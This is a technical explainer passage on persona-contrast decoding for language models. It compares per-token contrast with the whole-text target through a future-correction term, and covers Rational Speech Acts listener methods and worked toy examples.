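We can also ask what the rule should have done at each step. A program that samples from the target one token at a time needs the target's own next-token probabilities. To find the probability of token $y_t$ after the text so far, we add up the target's probabilities for all complete texts that begin with that text and that token, then compare the total with the totals for other tokens. Each of these texts shares the factors up to position $t$, so we can move them outside the sum. What remains inside is the future correction:

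$$\zeta_t = \sum_{y_{t+1:T}} \; \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} p_0(y_s \mid y_{<s})\, r_s^{\lambda} .$$

The exact rule is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; r_t^{\lambda}\; \zeta_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_0(v \mid y_{<t})\; r_t(v)^{\lambda}\; \zeta_t(v)} .$$

This is Tan and colleagues' Proposition 1, with $\lambda$ in place of their $1/\alpha$. The per-token rule is the same formula with every $\zeta_t$ set to 1. The value 1 is always correct at the last token, because there are no later tokens to sum over. In the A/B example, $\zeta_1$ is 8.11 for A and 1 for B, so the exact weights for the first token are 0.4 × 8.11 = 3.24 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.844 and 0.156, as in the target.

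An ordinary language model ($\lambda = 0$) does not need this correction because its probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1 whichever token came before. After reweighting, the weights of A's continuations add up to 8.11 and those of B's to 1, so the choice between A and B has to account for these totals.

The correction is also related to the step normalisers. Each term $p_0 r_s^\lambda$ equals the rule's own probability for that token times $Z_s$, so

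$$\zeta_t = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[ \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} Z_s \right],$$

the average product of the remaining normalisers over continuations that the per-token rule would write. A token needs a large correction if it tends to lead to places with large normalisers, even if those places are a hundred tokens away.

With base $p_+$, the correction has its own Rényi form, $\zeta_t = \exp(\lambda D_{1+\lambda})$, where the divergence now compares the two personas' distributions over the whole remaining text. The exact rule therefore adds $\lambda$ times the difference in these divergences to the log-odds between any two candidate tokens. This favours tokens after which the personas diverge more, even when the token itself is equally likely under both. For A against B, the token-by-token rule's odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 8.11 raises them to 5.4, which is again a probability of 0.844.

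In image generation, classifier-free guidance omits a close counterpart of this term, which Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) derived in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*. With a guidance weight of $w$, the omitted term comes from $w - 1$ times the Rényi divergence of order $w$ between the model's distributions over the finished picture with and without the caption, given the current noisy version. Since $w$ corresponds to $1 + \lambda$, this matches $\lambda D_{1+\lambda}$ exactly. The term would push the picture towards places where the two distributions differ most. In a one-dimensional test without it, the samples collapsed onto a single peak and missed other regions where the target had substantial probability. The term fades as the noise disappears, much as $\zeta_t$ becomes 1 at the last token. Developers often train a faster model to imitate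 a guided one, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* points out that the faster model inherits any systematic skew.

Tan and colleagues do not present their proposition as new mathematics. They describe it as a version of a known result from reinforcement learning, which they trace to Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018. The Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the best available total of immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows. A "soft" version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so that every option contributes something. If we write $V_t = \log \zeta_t$, the future correction satisfies an equation of this kind:

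$$V_t = \log \sum_{v} p_0(v \mid y_{\leq t})\, \exp\!\big(\lambda \log r_{t+1}(v) + V_{t+1}(v)\big).$$

The immediate reward is the next token's log-ratio, and the value is all the evidence that may follow, weighted by how likely the base model is to generate it. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) gives the same recursion, without the logarithm, for any next-token scores that do not sum to one.

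So an exact token-by-token rule does exist. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that any distribution over whole texts that can be normalised can also be written as a series of next-token distributions. For models with a finite number of states, a program can construct the exact version by adding up the weights of all paths from each state. A modern language model can distinguish every possible preceding text, so the sum can't be shortened this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, the sum for a single candidate has about $10^{94}$ terms. Tan and colleagues call the correction as intractable as $Z$, and search over partial drafts instead.

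### When the gap vanishes

The per-token rule matches the target exactly if the product of normalisers is the same for every text the rule can generate, even if individual normalisers vary. With base $p_-$ and strength 1, the rule returns $p_+$ and every $Z_t$ is 1, so the condition holds. The rule is also exact at strength 0 with any base, and for texts of only one token.

The token-by-token rule is also exact if all texts have the same length and the size of the disagreement at each step depends only on the position, not on the words so far. If the personas also diverged after B, with the same 0.9 and 0.1, then $Z_2$ would be 8.11 on both branches and the target would open with A 40% of the time, as the rule does. The error therefore depends on how unevenly the disagreement is spread across texts. Two personas that differ strongly but equally everywhere would cause no error if all texts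 had the same length.

In practice, replies vary in length. Suppose every step normaliser is 1.1 regardless of the text. If one reply is 50 tokens longer than another, its product of normalisers is 117 times as large, so the per-token rule produces far too few long replies relative to the target. The model ends a reply by generating an end marker, and the rule sets that marker's probability without the evidence that further tokens would have supplied.

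If the personas are similar, the gap between the per-token rule and the target is small. Suppose that after A the dog lover chooses X 60% of the time and the cat lover 40%. Then $Z_2$ is 1.17, and the target opens with A 43.8% of the time, against 40% under the rule. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for their averages, the KL divergence between the rule and the target shrinks with the fourth power of the distance between the models. The same order applies to contrast at a fixed strength, because the logarithm of the normaliser shrinks with the square of the distance, and the KL divergence depends on the square of how much that logarithm varies. In this example, halving the difference between the personas, to 55% and 45%, reduces the divergence by a factor of about 15. Much of the error in a real text may therefore come from a few places where the two prompts lead to very different predictions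 for the next word.

### Greedy choice adds a separate error

Most tests of persona contrast used greedy choice, which causes an error that has nothing to do with the future correction. In the A/B example, we can combine each way of scoring tokens with each way of choosing them, and see how often the text opens with A:

| Token scores | Sampling | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token rule | 40% | 0% |
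| With the future correction | 84.4% | 100% |

The target value is 84.4%. Leaving out the correction moves us up the first column, from 84.4% to 40%. Greedy choice moves us along a row, to 0% or 100%. Even with perfect scores, greedy choice would produce "A X" every time, although the target also contains replies about the weather. Ordinary prompting, which involves no contrast, has this error too. Greedy choice from $p_+$ never opens with A, although $p_+$ gives A a probability of 0.4.

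The two errors can reinforce each other, as they do here. The per-token rule makes B more likely than A, although A is more likely under the target, so sharpening the per-token distribution moves it further from the target. At temperature 0.5 the rule opens with A 31% of the time, and at temperature 0 it never does. When Dong and colleagues ran their persona contrasts at temperature 0, an opening that was slightly less likely than another could never appear, however much evidence for the persona would have followed it.

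Such reversals also occur in a simpler kind of steering that sharpens a model's whole-text distribution by raising it to a power $\alpha$ above 1. Lowering the temperature applies that power to each token separately. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two are not the same. In one of its toy models, the vocabulary has an ordinary token and an end marker, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and a text can have at most two tokens. Stopping at once has probability 1/2, and the two longer texts have probability 1/4 each. Squaring these text probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of stopping at once to 2/3, but squaring and rescaling the token probabilities leaves it at 1/2, because the two tokens remain equally likely.

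*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) expresses the missing correction for this case using Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible continuations are. The paper tests the formula on an artificial model in which a few words are common and many are rare, as in real language, for six powers between 1.1 and 8. In some of its examples, low temperature increases the advantage of the more probable of two tokens, and greedy choice always takes that token, but the whole-text distribution favours the other one because its continuations are more concentrated.

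Power sharpening is a special case of contrast. If the unwanted distribution gave every next token the same probability, the token ratio would be proportional to $p_+$. The per-token rule with base $p_+$ would then be sampling at temperature $1/(1+\lambda)$, while the whole-text target, for texts of equal length, would be $p_+$ raised to the power $1+\lambda$.

### A test with two prompts on GPT-2

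In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared per-token and whole-text scores on real sentences. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were probable under both, ideally ones naming physicists who also write books. They collected 200 completions with beam search, ranking unfinished ones by the per-token product of the two prompts.

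Chan and colleagues then scored each completed sentence in two ways. The per-token score multiplies the two prompts' probabilities for each next token, rescales at every step, and multiplies the results across the sentence. The whole-string score multiplies the two prompts' probabilities for the complete sentence and rescales only once, over the 200 completions. As a check, they expressed the combination directly in a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is", and recorded each completion's probability under it. The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, while the per-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24).

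The two scores use the same sentences, model and token probabilities. By the identity above, they differ only by the product of the step normalisers and a constant, so that product alone explains the drop from 0.958 to 0.090. The per-token score gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." relative to the whole-string product. Chan and colleagues explain that words such as "a" and "my" are likely next words under both prompts, so the per-token product gives them high probability early on, before it is clear where the sentence is going. "Carl" is a less likely opening, but it can lead to a name that fits both prompts well.

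This experiment multiplies the next-token probabilities from two prompts, whereas persona contrast divides one by the other. The derivation still applies because it doesn't depend on the sign of the exponents. Any rule that raises next-token probabilities to powers, multiplies them and rescales at each step will differ from its whole-text version by the product of the normalisers. The direction of the error does not carry over, because the normaliser is small when we multiply prompts whose likely next words hardly overlap, but large when we divide with base $p_+$ and the prompts differ. The experiment shows that the missing product can matter a lot in natural sentences, but it does not measure the gap for persona contrast. It also covers only one pair of prompts on an old model, with completions selected by a search that used one of the two scores being compared.

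Per-token combination can nevertheless work well on average. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines models trained on different rewards to predict how a model trained on a new reward would behave. Its target is a weighted product over whole texts, but it samples from the per-token version as an approximation, noting that the two are similar when the normalisers do not depend on the text generated. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the combination recovered most of the reward gained by training on the new reward, often with errors comparable to the difference between two training runs. This is good evidence that the approximation can preserve average behaviour, but the average reward can be right even when individual kinds of reply are far too common or too rare. In the A/B example, a judge who gave equal marks to dog stories and weather reports would see almost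 no difference between the rule and the target.

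## Choosing words so that a listener can identify the persona

Other methods replace the raw ratio with the probability that an imagined listener would assign to the wanted persona, given the text so far. At each step, the program favours words that raise this probability. It calculates the probability as the Bayes posterior described earlier, usually with numbers from the same language model. At low strength, the gap between word-by-word and whole-text choice is smaller than with the raw ratio, as we might expect because a posterior can never exceed one.

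### The Rational Speech Acts model

The idea comes from linguistics, where Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model in 2012 to explain how people convey more than their words literally state. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) note in *Must AI Spell It Out?* that the model explains, for example, why "some" suggests "not all". A speaker who meant "all" could have said so. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) report in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that models of this kind have consistently predicted human behaviour correctly.

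The version used with language models has three parts. A literal speaker, $S_0(u \mid i)$, gives the probability of an utterance $u$ for an intended meaning $i$, with no thought for the audience. A listener applies Bayes' rule to work back from the utterance to the meaning. A pragmatic speaker then chooses utterances that are both natural and easy to interpret:

$$L(i \mid u) \propto S_0(u \mid i)\,P(i), \qquad S_1(u \mid i) \propto S_0(u \mid i)\; L(i \mid u)^{\alpha} .$$

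If the "meaning" is a persona, $S_0$ is the model under that persona's prompt. With two candidate personas and $\alpha = 1$, $S_1$ is the posterior target with base $p_+$. The exponent $\alpha$ differs from the strength $\lambda$ because $\alpha$ applies to a probability and $\lambda$ applies to a ratio.

### The red dress

These formulas describe complete utterances, but people speak one word at a time. In *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018) compared a speaker that reasons over whole utterances with one that applies the same reasoning to each word. In their example, a speaker wants to point out a red dress when a blue dress and a red hat are also present. The only possible utterances are "dress", "red dress" and "red object". The listener is literal and splits its probability evenly among the objects that fit the description. The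 speaker is not penalized for extra words.

| Utterance | Listener's probability for the red dress | Whole-utterance speaker | Word-by-word speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dress" | 1/2 | 25% | 43% |
| "red dress" | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| "red object" | 1/2 | 25% | 19% |

The whole-utterance speaker prefers "red dress", the only unambiguous description. The word-by-word speaker prefers "dress", although "red" is its more likely first word. For a partial utterance, the listener counts the ways of completing it truthfully. "Red" has two true completions for the red dress and one for the red hat, so the listener gives the red dress a probability of 2/3 after "red", compared with 1/2 after "dress". Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 100% gives "red" 57% and "dress" 43%. The speaker can only stop after "dress", so that utterance keeps the full 43%, while the 57% is split between the two ways to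 continue after "red".

Part of this reversal comes from the speakers' starting probabilities rather than from the listener. The word-by-word speaker starts with every available word equally likely, while the whole-utterance speaker starts with every utterance equally likely. A language model has no such mismatch, because its probability for "red" already includes every continuation. If the base gives each of the three utterances a probability of one third, the word-by-word speaker says "red dress" 48.5% of the time and "dress" 27.3%, close to the whole-utterance figures of 50% and 25%. The remaining difference comes from the missing future correction. The example therefore proves that the two speakers differ, but they would differ less with a language model as the base.

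### When the word-by-word speaker is the better model of people

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues did not treat the difference as an error. English speakers often say "the red dress" when only one dress is in view, and Spanish speakers mention the colour less often. To model this, they used a scene with a red dress and a blue hat, and gave every word a penalty of 1, which divides an utterance's weight by $e$ for each word.

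| Speaker | "dress" / "vestido" | "red dress" / "vestido rojo" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-utterance, both languages | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Word-by-word, English | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word-by-word, Spanish | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In English, "red" and "dress" identify the object equally well as first words and have the same cost, so each gets probability 0.5. After "red", the word "dress" has to follow. Its cost of 1 has no effect, because a single option is always rescaled to probability 1. In Spanish the noun comes first, and the speaker then chooses between stopping, which has no cost, and adding "rojo", which has one, so cost still affects the choice. Because of this difference in word order, the two speakers differ in English but not in Spanish.

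They also ran both speakers on TUNA, a collection of human descriptions of pictured furniture and people, allowing at most two words and again penalizing each word. Across 114 trials with pictures of people, the whole-utterance speaker ranked 120 two-word descriptions as best, counting ties, and the word-by-word speaker ranked 287. For 83 furniture trials, the counts were 88 and 149. When the target was the only grey object in one scene, the whole-utterance speaker chose "grey". The word-by-word speaker had to divide that word's probability between stopping and adding "desk", and chose "right middle" instead. These counts confirm that the word-by-word speaker favours longer descriptions, but they don't measure how often either speaker matched what people actually said.

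Cohn-Gordon and colleagues guarantee that, when utterances carry no penalty, greedy word-by-word choice produces an utterance that leads the literal listener to the right object with at least the probability of a random guess. With three objects, that is only one third. The same reasoning applies to personas. A Bayesian listener's current probability for the right persona is an average of the probabilities it would assign after each possible next word, so at least one next word does not lower it. In the red dress scene, greedy choice does better than this bound. It picks "red" and then "dress", which together are unambiguous, even though the word-by-word distribution gives plain "dress" a higher probability than "red dress". The guarantee holds only if the speaker chooses words solely by their effect on the listener. If the speaker also weighs how natural each word is, it can choose a fluent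 word that points to the wrong persona.

### An imagined listener for dialogue personas

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) applied the word-by-word speaker to chatbots in *Will I Sound Like Me?*. They started from a failure of existing chatbots, which often preferred replies that contradicted their assigned persona. In the PersonaChat dataset, each participant receives a few sentences describing a persona and chats in that role. The Dialogue NLI test set takes 542 of these dialogues and supplies 31 candidate replies for each: the human's real reply, 10 that agree with the persona, 10 that are neutral and 10 that contradict it. A model ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to them. Random ranking would put a contradictory reply first 32% of the time, but the three chatbots tested did so 42% to 47% of the time.

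Kim and colleagues found that, in the contradictory replies that the models ranked first, the contradicting words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for the corresponding words in the human replies. For a persona that included the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair", the model gave "brown" a probability of about 6% in the contradictory reply and "blonde" about 0.2% in the human one. The averages overstate the problem somewhat, because the comparison selects contradictory replies to which the model had already assigned a high probability. The rankings are not affected by this selection, and they also show that the persona descriptions largely failed to influence the models.

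The remedy adds a listener who tries to pick the speaker's persona out of three candidates, the assigned one and two distractors. Leaving out the dialogue history, which every term shares, the listener's probability for persona $i$ after token $u_t$ is

$$L_t(i) = \frac{S_0(u_t \mid i, u_{<t})^{\beta}\; p_t(i)}{\sum_{i'} S_0(u_t \mid i', u_{<t})^{\beta}\; p_t(i')} .$$

Here $p_t(i)$ is the listener's prior before the token, which starts at one third for each persona, and $\beta$ sets how much each token counts as evidence. The speaker weights its ordinary next-token probabilities by the listener's result, and that result becomes the prior for the next token:

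$$S_1(u_t \mid i, u_{<t}) \propto S_0(u_t \mid i, u_{<t})\; L_t(i)^{\alpha}, \qquad p_{t+1}(i) = L_t(i) .$$

The distractors serve the same purpose as the unwanted prompt. Earlier RSA systems picked distractors by hand or at random, but Kim and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the choice, so they trained a memory network to select distractors for each conversation. Its training labels were the personas that, when used as distractors, best helped the model rank the human reply first. The table shows the share of dialogues in which a contradictory reply ranked first, with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$.

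| Chatbot | No listener | Listener, random distractors | Listener, learned distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 29.7% | 19.7% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 30.6% | 19.6% |

Using better distractors removed nearly as many contradictions as adding the listener had. With the learned distractors, TransferTransfo also ranked the human reply first more often, 18.8% of the time against 11.1%. In a separate comparison on ControlSeq2Seq, the personas least similar to the assigned one made slightly better distractors than the most similar ones, and the learned selection beat both. The wording of the unwanted prompt in a pair of contrast prompts therefore probably matters a great deal.

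The gains were smaller on PersonaChat. Blender picked the human reply out of 20 candidates 29.1% of the time, up from 27.6%. An automatic score for agreement with the persona rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but perplexity on the human replies worsened from 12.0 to 13.2. Human judges rated 250 TransferTransfo replies for consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.53 to 0.61 with no loss of engagement. All three chatbots date from 2019 and 2020, so these figures are little evidence of how often a current model contradicts its persona.

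A classifier that checked finished replies removed more contradictions than the listener did. When Kim and colleagues added this classifier, which was trained to detect contradictions between sentences, TransferTransfo's contradiction rate fell to 9.8% without the listener and to 5.4% with it. The listener needs no labelled contradictions, but it favours any wording that helps identify the persona description, including the description's own. For a construction worker with five cats, raising $\alpha$ from 8 to 10 turned a sensible reply about building houses into a claim that construction workers earn cats.

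### Remembering evidence and anticipating it

Updating the prior after each word lets earlier words keep influencing the listener's estimate of the persona. In the iron example, "hot" is slight evidence for the assistant. A listener that started afresh at that word would give the child a probability of 0.44, but one that had already seen "Very" would still give the child 0.83.

This memory changes how hard the method pushes. Suppose there are two candidate personas, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 8$, and consider a token with a ratio of 6. If the listener is at even odds, the token gains a factor of 75 over a token with a ratio of 1. If the listener already gives the wanted persona 96%, the gain is only 1.3. For ratios near 1, the rule behaves like ordinary contrast with strength

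$$\lambda \approx \alpha\,(1 - b),$$

where $b$ is the listener's current probability for the wanted persona. The method pushes hard when the text so far sounds like someone else and eases off once the persona is clear. Plain per-token contrast has a fixed strength and cannot do this.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the listener's memory of earlier words mattered. On Dialogue NLI, models chose the human reply significantly more often with their update than when the prior was reset to equal probabilities at every word. An update from earlier work, which multiplies in the current word's likelihood a second time, did little better than resetting. Kim and colleagues argue that this double counting makes the prior reflect mainly the latest word. Their equations suggest a different explanation. Applied repeatedly, the older update still accumulates evidence from every word, but it raises each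 likelihood to the power $1 + \beta$ instead of $\beta$, so the listener gives the words too much weight and becomes overconfident. Accuracy also fell when $\beta$ itself was large, which fits this explanation.

However good the memory, it covers only words already written. We can see what is missing by multiplying the rule's steps together. Write $b_t$ for the listener's probability for the wanted persona after $t$ tokens, and take $p_+$ as the base. At step $t$ the rule multiplies each candidate by $b_t^\alpha$. Dividing every candidate by $b_{t-1}^\alpha$ changes nothing, because that number is the same for all of them. The factors then cancel from one step to the next, and for a whole text

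$$q(y) = \frac{p_+(y)\,(b_T / b_0)^{\alpha}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p_+(v \mid y_{<t}) \left( \frac{b_t(v)}{b_{t-1}} \right)^{\alpha} .$$

The numerator contains the listener's final judgment of the complete text, so the rule keeps all the past evidence. The whole-text version has the same numerator, up to a constant, but doesn't have the product in the denominator. That product depends on the text, as it does with plain contrast.

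In the A/B example, both personas open with A equally often, so the listener is still at even odds after the first word. With no earlier evidence to use either, the word-by-word speaker opens with A 40% of the time. After A, the wanted persona chooses X with probability 0.9, which raises the listener's probability for that persona to 0.9, and Y with probability 0.1, which lowers it to 0.1. The listener's expected probability after A is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After B it stays at 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the whole-text speaker gives A a weight of 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.328 and B a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it opens with A 52.2% of the time.

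That gap is much smaller than for the sequence ratio, where the target opened with A 84.4% of the time. From even odds, the listener's probability can at most double. But raising it to a power relaxes that limit:

| Power $\alpha$ | Future correction for A relative to B | Whole-text speaker opens with A | Word-by-word speaker opens with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 52.2% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.92 | 66.1% | 40% |
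| 8 | 99.2 | 98.5% | 40% |

Kim and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ on PersonaChat and 8 on Dialogue NLI, and at these strengths a bounded posterior offers little protection. Their chatbots also generated replies greedily, which adds a separate error.

Their ranking tests could have measured the gap directly. The candidates were complete replies, so scoring them as whole utterances would have required no search, only multiplying the base model's probability for each reply by the listener's final probability raised to the power $\alpha$. The published results compare the word-by-word speaker with chatbots that have no listener, but not with a pragmatic speaker that scores whole utterances.

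### Later systems

Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes*, applied the method to empathy instead of personas, steering replies towards words that explain why the other person feels as they do. The later method most similar to persona contrast is *RSA-Control*, in which Wang and Demberg (2024) describe the wanted and unwanted styles in prompts and carry the listener's probability forward token by token. To make Llama-2-7B-chat summarise news for young readers, they contrasted a prompt for a primary-school student with one for a college professor. A plain instruction raised a standard ease-of-reading score from 53.6 to 76.1, and adding the listener raised it to 79.6. The calculation is the same as in persona contrast, although these prompts describe an audience rather than a speaker.

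The listener worked better when its prompts left out the news article. With the article included, the method struggled to improve on plain prompting. A listener built from a small GPT-2 model recognised toxic text with about 76% accuracy, slightly better than listeners built from larger models. The larger models seemed to favour the exact words of the prompt and gave lower scores to synonyms.

Wang and Demberg adjust $\alpha$ at every step, testing the five most probable tokens to decide how strongly to steer the text. On toxic prompts $\alpha$ went as high as 25. The adjustment considers only one token ahead. In the A/B example it would change nothing at the first token, because the listener gives the persona the same probability after A as after B, and equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power.

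They also compared the word-by-word speaker with one that generates complete continuations and lets the listener pick the best. On 100 toxic prompts, a single word-by-word continuation was less toxic than the listener's choice from 200 complete ones, and about as good as the one the scoring tool itself rated least toxic of 20. This seems to favour word-by-word choice, but the methods differ in which texts they can produce as well as in how far ahead they look. Picking from 200 samples can only find what the base model already writes about once in 200 attempts, whereas a high $\alpha$ can push generation into text that the base model would almost never produce. The test shows which method reduces toxicity with less computation, but not which one produces texts in the right proportions.

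For short utterances, a program can reweight complete candidates directly. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) samples whole image descriptions and scores them with both a speaker model and a listener model. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) does the same with a language model that gives a single clue to a position on a scale, weighting 32 candidate clues by the listener's chance of guessing correctly. *CRAFT* (2026) uses the whole-utterance formula for several speakers who each have only part of the information. It credits Nguyen (2024) with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback fits the same formula, with a learned reward as the listener.

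A speaker can also plan several messages ahead. Das and colleagues tested a planner that alerts people to problems on four simulated drones. It shortens an alert when the listener can infer the rest, which leaves more time to announce later problems. Among 114 participants, those with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, against 78.5% for those with an ordinary assistant, which announced each problem in full as it arose. By the fourth and fifth time steps, the ordinary assistant had run out of speaking time and announced none of the late problems, while the planner announced 83% of them. The ordinary assistant had no model of the listener, so the result combines the benefit of modeling the listener with the benefit of planning. Separating the two would take a third assistant that models the listener but doesn't plan ahead.

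## Which persona traits token-by-token contrast catches and which it misses

Conditioning a whole text on a persona does better than token-by-token contrast only if an early choice changes what can be said later, just as planning ahead helps a speaker only in that case. Token-by-token contrast therefore does not necessarily miss a trait that takes many tokens to show, such as a habit of phrasing or a readiness to admit mistakes. We can check this with a small model of each kind of trait. Throughout, the base is $p_+$, the strength is 1 unless stated otherwise, and the probabilities are invented.

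### A slight lean in word choice

Some traits consist of a weak preference repeated many times. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, and each is a choice between a plain word and a formal one. The wanted persona picks the plain word 55% of the time and the unwanted persona 45%. On average, each token the wanted persona writes adds 0.02 nats of evidence for that persona, where one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. A 20-token sentence yields only 0.4 nats, or odds of 1.5 to 1, while the whole text yields 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1.

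For this trait, the per-token rule matches the whole-text target exactly. At every step it raises the plain word's probability from 55% to 64.6%, so the average 500-token text contains 323 plain words instead of 275. Ordinary prompting would reach 323 in roughly one text in 100,000. The step normaliser is 1.04 whichever words came before. Over 500 tokens the normalisers multiply to about 400 million, but this product is the same for every text, so it doesn't change the texts' relative probabilities.

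The two methods also differ when the subject of the text determines how many chances the persona has to affect word choice, just as they do when replies vary in length. If two subjects are equally likely but one offers 100 more of these word choices, the whole-text target favours that subject by about 50 to 1, while the per-token rule still picks each subject half the time.

### Keeping to an earlier answer

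Other traits link distant parts of a text. Suppose a reply answers a yes-or-no question in its first word and again in its last. Both personas start with "yes" or "no" equally often, and they agree on everything in between. At the end, the wanted persona repeats its first answer 90% of the time, and the unwanted persona reverses it 90% of the time.

The first token is neutral, with a ratio of 1. The last token has a ratio of 9 if it repeats the first answer and 1/9 if it reverses it. After contrast, the reply is consistent 99.9% of the time, exactly as often as under the whole-text target. This works even when hundreds of tokens separate the two answers, because the model calculates the last token's probability from all the text before it, including the first answer. The ratio also falls at a word that contradicts an assigned persona, the kind of contradiction that Kim and colleagues' listener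 reduced.

The rule is exact here because the personas disagree equally strongly after "yes" and after "no". If one persona repeated a "no" 60% of the time and the other 40%, the normaliser after "no" would be 1.17 instead of 8.11. The target would then open with "yes" 87% of the time, while the rule would still do so 50% of the time.

### Traits that need an opening

Some traits can appear only if the text has already created an opportunity for them. If a user asks why Einstein failed maths at school, a reply that begins "Einstein failed maths because" has accepted the false premise, while one that begins "Einstein's school records" can still challenge it. A persona that readily challenges premises may not strongly favour either opening.

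Admitting an error works the same way. Suppose a user asks a follow-up question about an answer that contained a mistake. Both personas start by rechecking the answer 10% of the time and otherwise only add detail. After rechecking, the candid persona admits the error 80% of the time and the defensive persona 10%. Replies that only add detail never mention the error, and both personas write them the same way.

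| Strength $\lambda$ | Per-token rule: rechecks | Per-token rule: admits error | Whole-text target: rechecks | Whole-text target: admits error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.0% | 85.1% | 85.0% |

Once the persona starts rechecking, the per-token rule makes it almost perfectly candid. But as in the A/B example, no contrast strength makes it more likely to start rechecking, so admissions can't rise above 10%. To an operator who wants a candid assistant, the contrast therefore appears to have no effect in nine out of ten replies.

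Length alone can even reduce the gap. Suppose a longer reply offers 20 separate chances to start rechecking, each taken 10% of the time, and only the first recheck counts. The per-token rule then produces a recheck in 88% of replies, compared with 98% under the target. A single choice between two openings was enough to produce a large gap, but 500 tokens of slightly plainer wording produced none. The per-token rule therefore fails when different early choices lead to different amounts of later disagreement between the personas, not simply because a trait takes many tokens to show.

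### Does $p_+$ already account for the future?

A reasonable objection is that we shouldn't need to account for future text again, because the probability a model gives to an opening already equals the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with it. If candid people recheck their answers more often, a good model under the candid prompt should make rechecking more likely from the first word.

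The objection is right about ordinary prompting, but amplification needs a different sum. Apart from factors that are the same for every candidate, the two methods weight a candidate token $v$ by

$$\text{per-token rule:}\quad \Big(\sum_{y} p_+(y)\Big)^{1+\lambda} \Big(\sum_{y} p_-(y)\Big)^{-\lambda}, \qquad \text{target:}\quad \sum_{y} p_+(y)^{1+\lambda}\, p_-(y)^{-\lambda},$$

where each sum runs over all complete texts that begin with the text so far followed by $v$. The rule adds up the futures first and then applies the powers. The target applies the powers to each future and then adds up the results.

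In the error example with $\lambda = 1$, the candid persona gives probability 0.08 to rechecking and admitting, and 0.02 to rechecking and denying. The defensive persona gives them 0.01 and 0.09. Each persona's probabilities add up to 0.10, so the rule's weight for rechecking is $0.10^2/0.10 = 0.10$. The target's weight is $0.08^2/0.01 + 0.02^2/0.09 = 0.644$. The rule's weight is lower because it sums the probabilities before comparing the personas, which hides the 8 to 1 ratio for rechecking and admitting, the text we wanted to amplify.

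By Hölder's inequality, the target's weight is at least as large as the rule's. The two weights are equal only if the sequence ratio is the same for every possible continuation, or if $\lambda = 0$, when both formulas reduce to the sum of $p_+$. So $p_+$ sums over possible continuations, but with each one's probability raised only to the first power.

The objection is still useful, because few openings will be completely neutral in practice. Suppose the candid persona rechecks 20% of the time and the defensive one 5%. The rule now raises rechecking from 20% to 54%, and the target raises it to 88%. The per-token rule works much better when the model has learned which openings lead to a trait, but it is still inexact.

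### Traits that the two prompts barely separate

Looking ahead helps little when the two prompts produce a trait almost equally often. Suppose 10.1% of texts show dry wit under the wanted prompt and 10% under the unwanted one, and the sequence ratio depends only on whether the wit is present. A witty text then has a ratio of 1.01. Under the whole-text target at $\lambda = 1$, 10.2% of texts are witty, so even a perfect sampler would barely improve on the wanted prompt alone.

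Raising the strength $\lambda$ is impractical. It would have to be about 198 to put wit in half of all texts. In a real model, the prompts would also differ in ways unrelated to wit, and the target would amplify those differences too. At that strength, a phrase unrelated to wit that was 10% more likely under the wanted prompt would have its weight multiplied by about 150 million.

Changing the persona in a real prompt can have a very small effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) changed only the identity named in a prompt and measured the probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Performance was significantly worse with a student described in negative terms than with students described in positive terms, but the probability differed by only 0.0027 on average.

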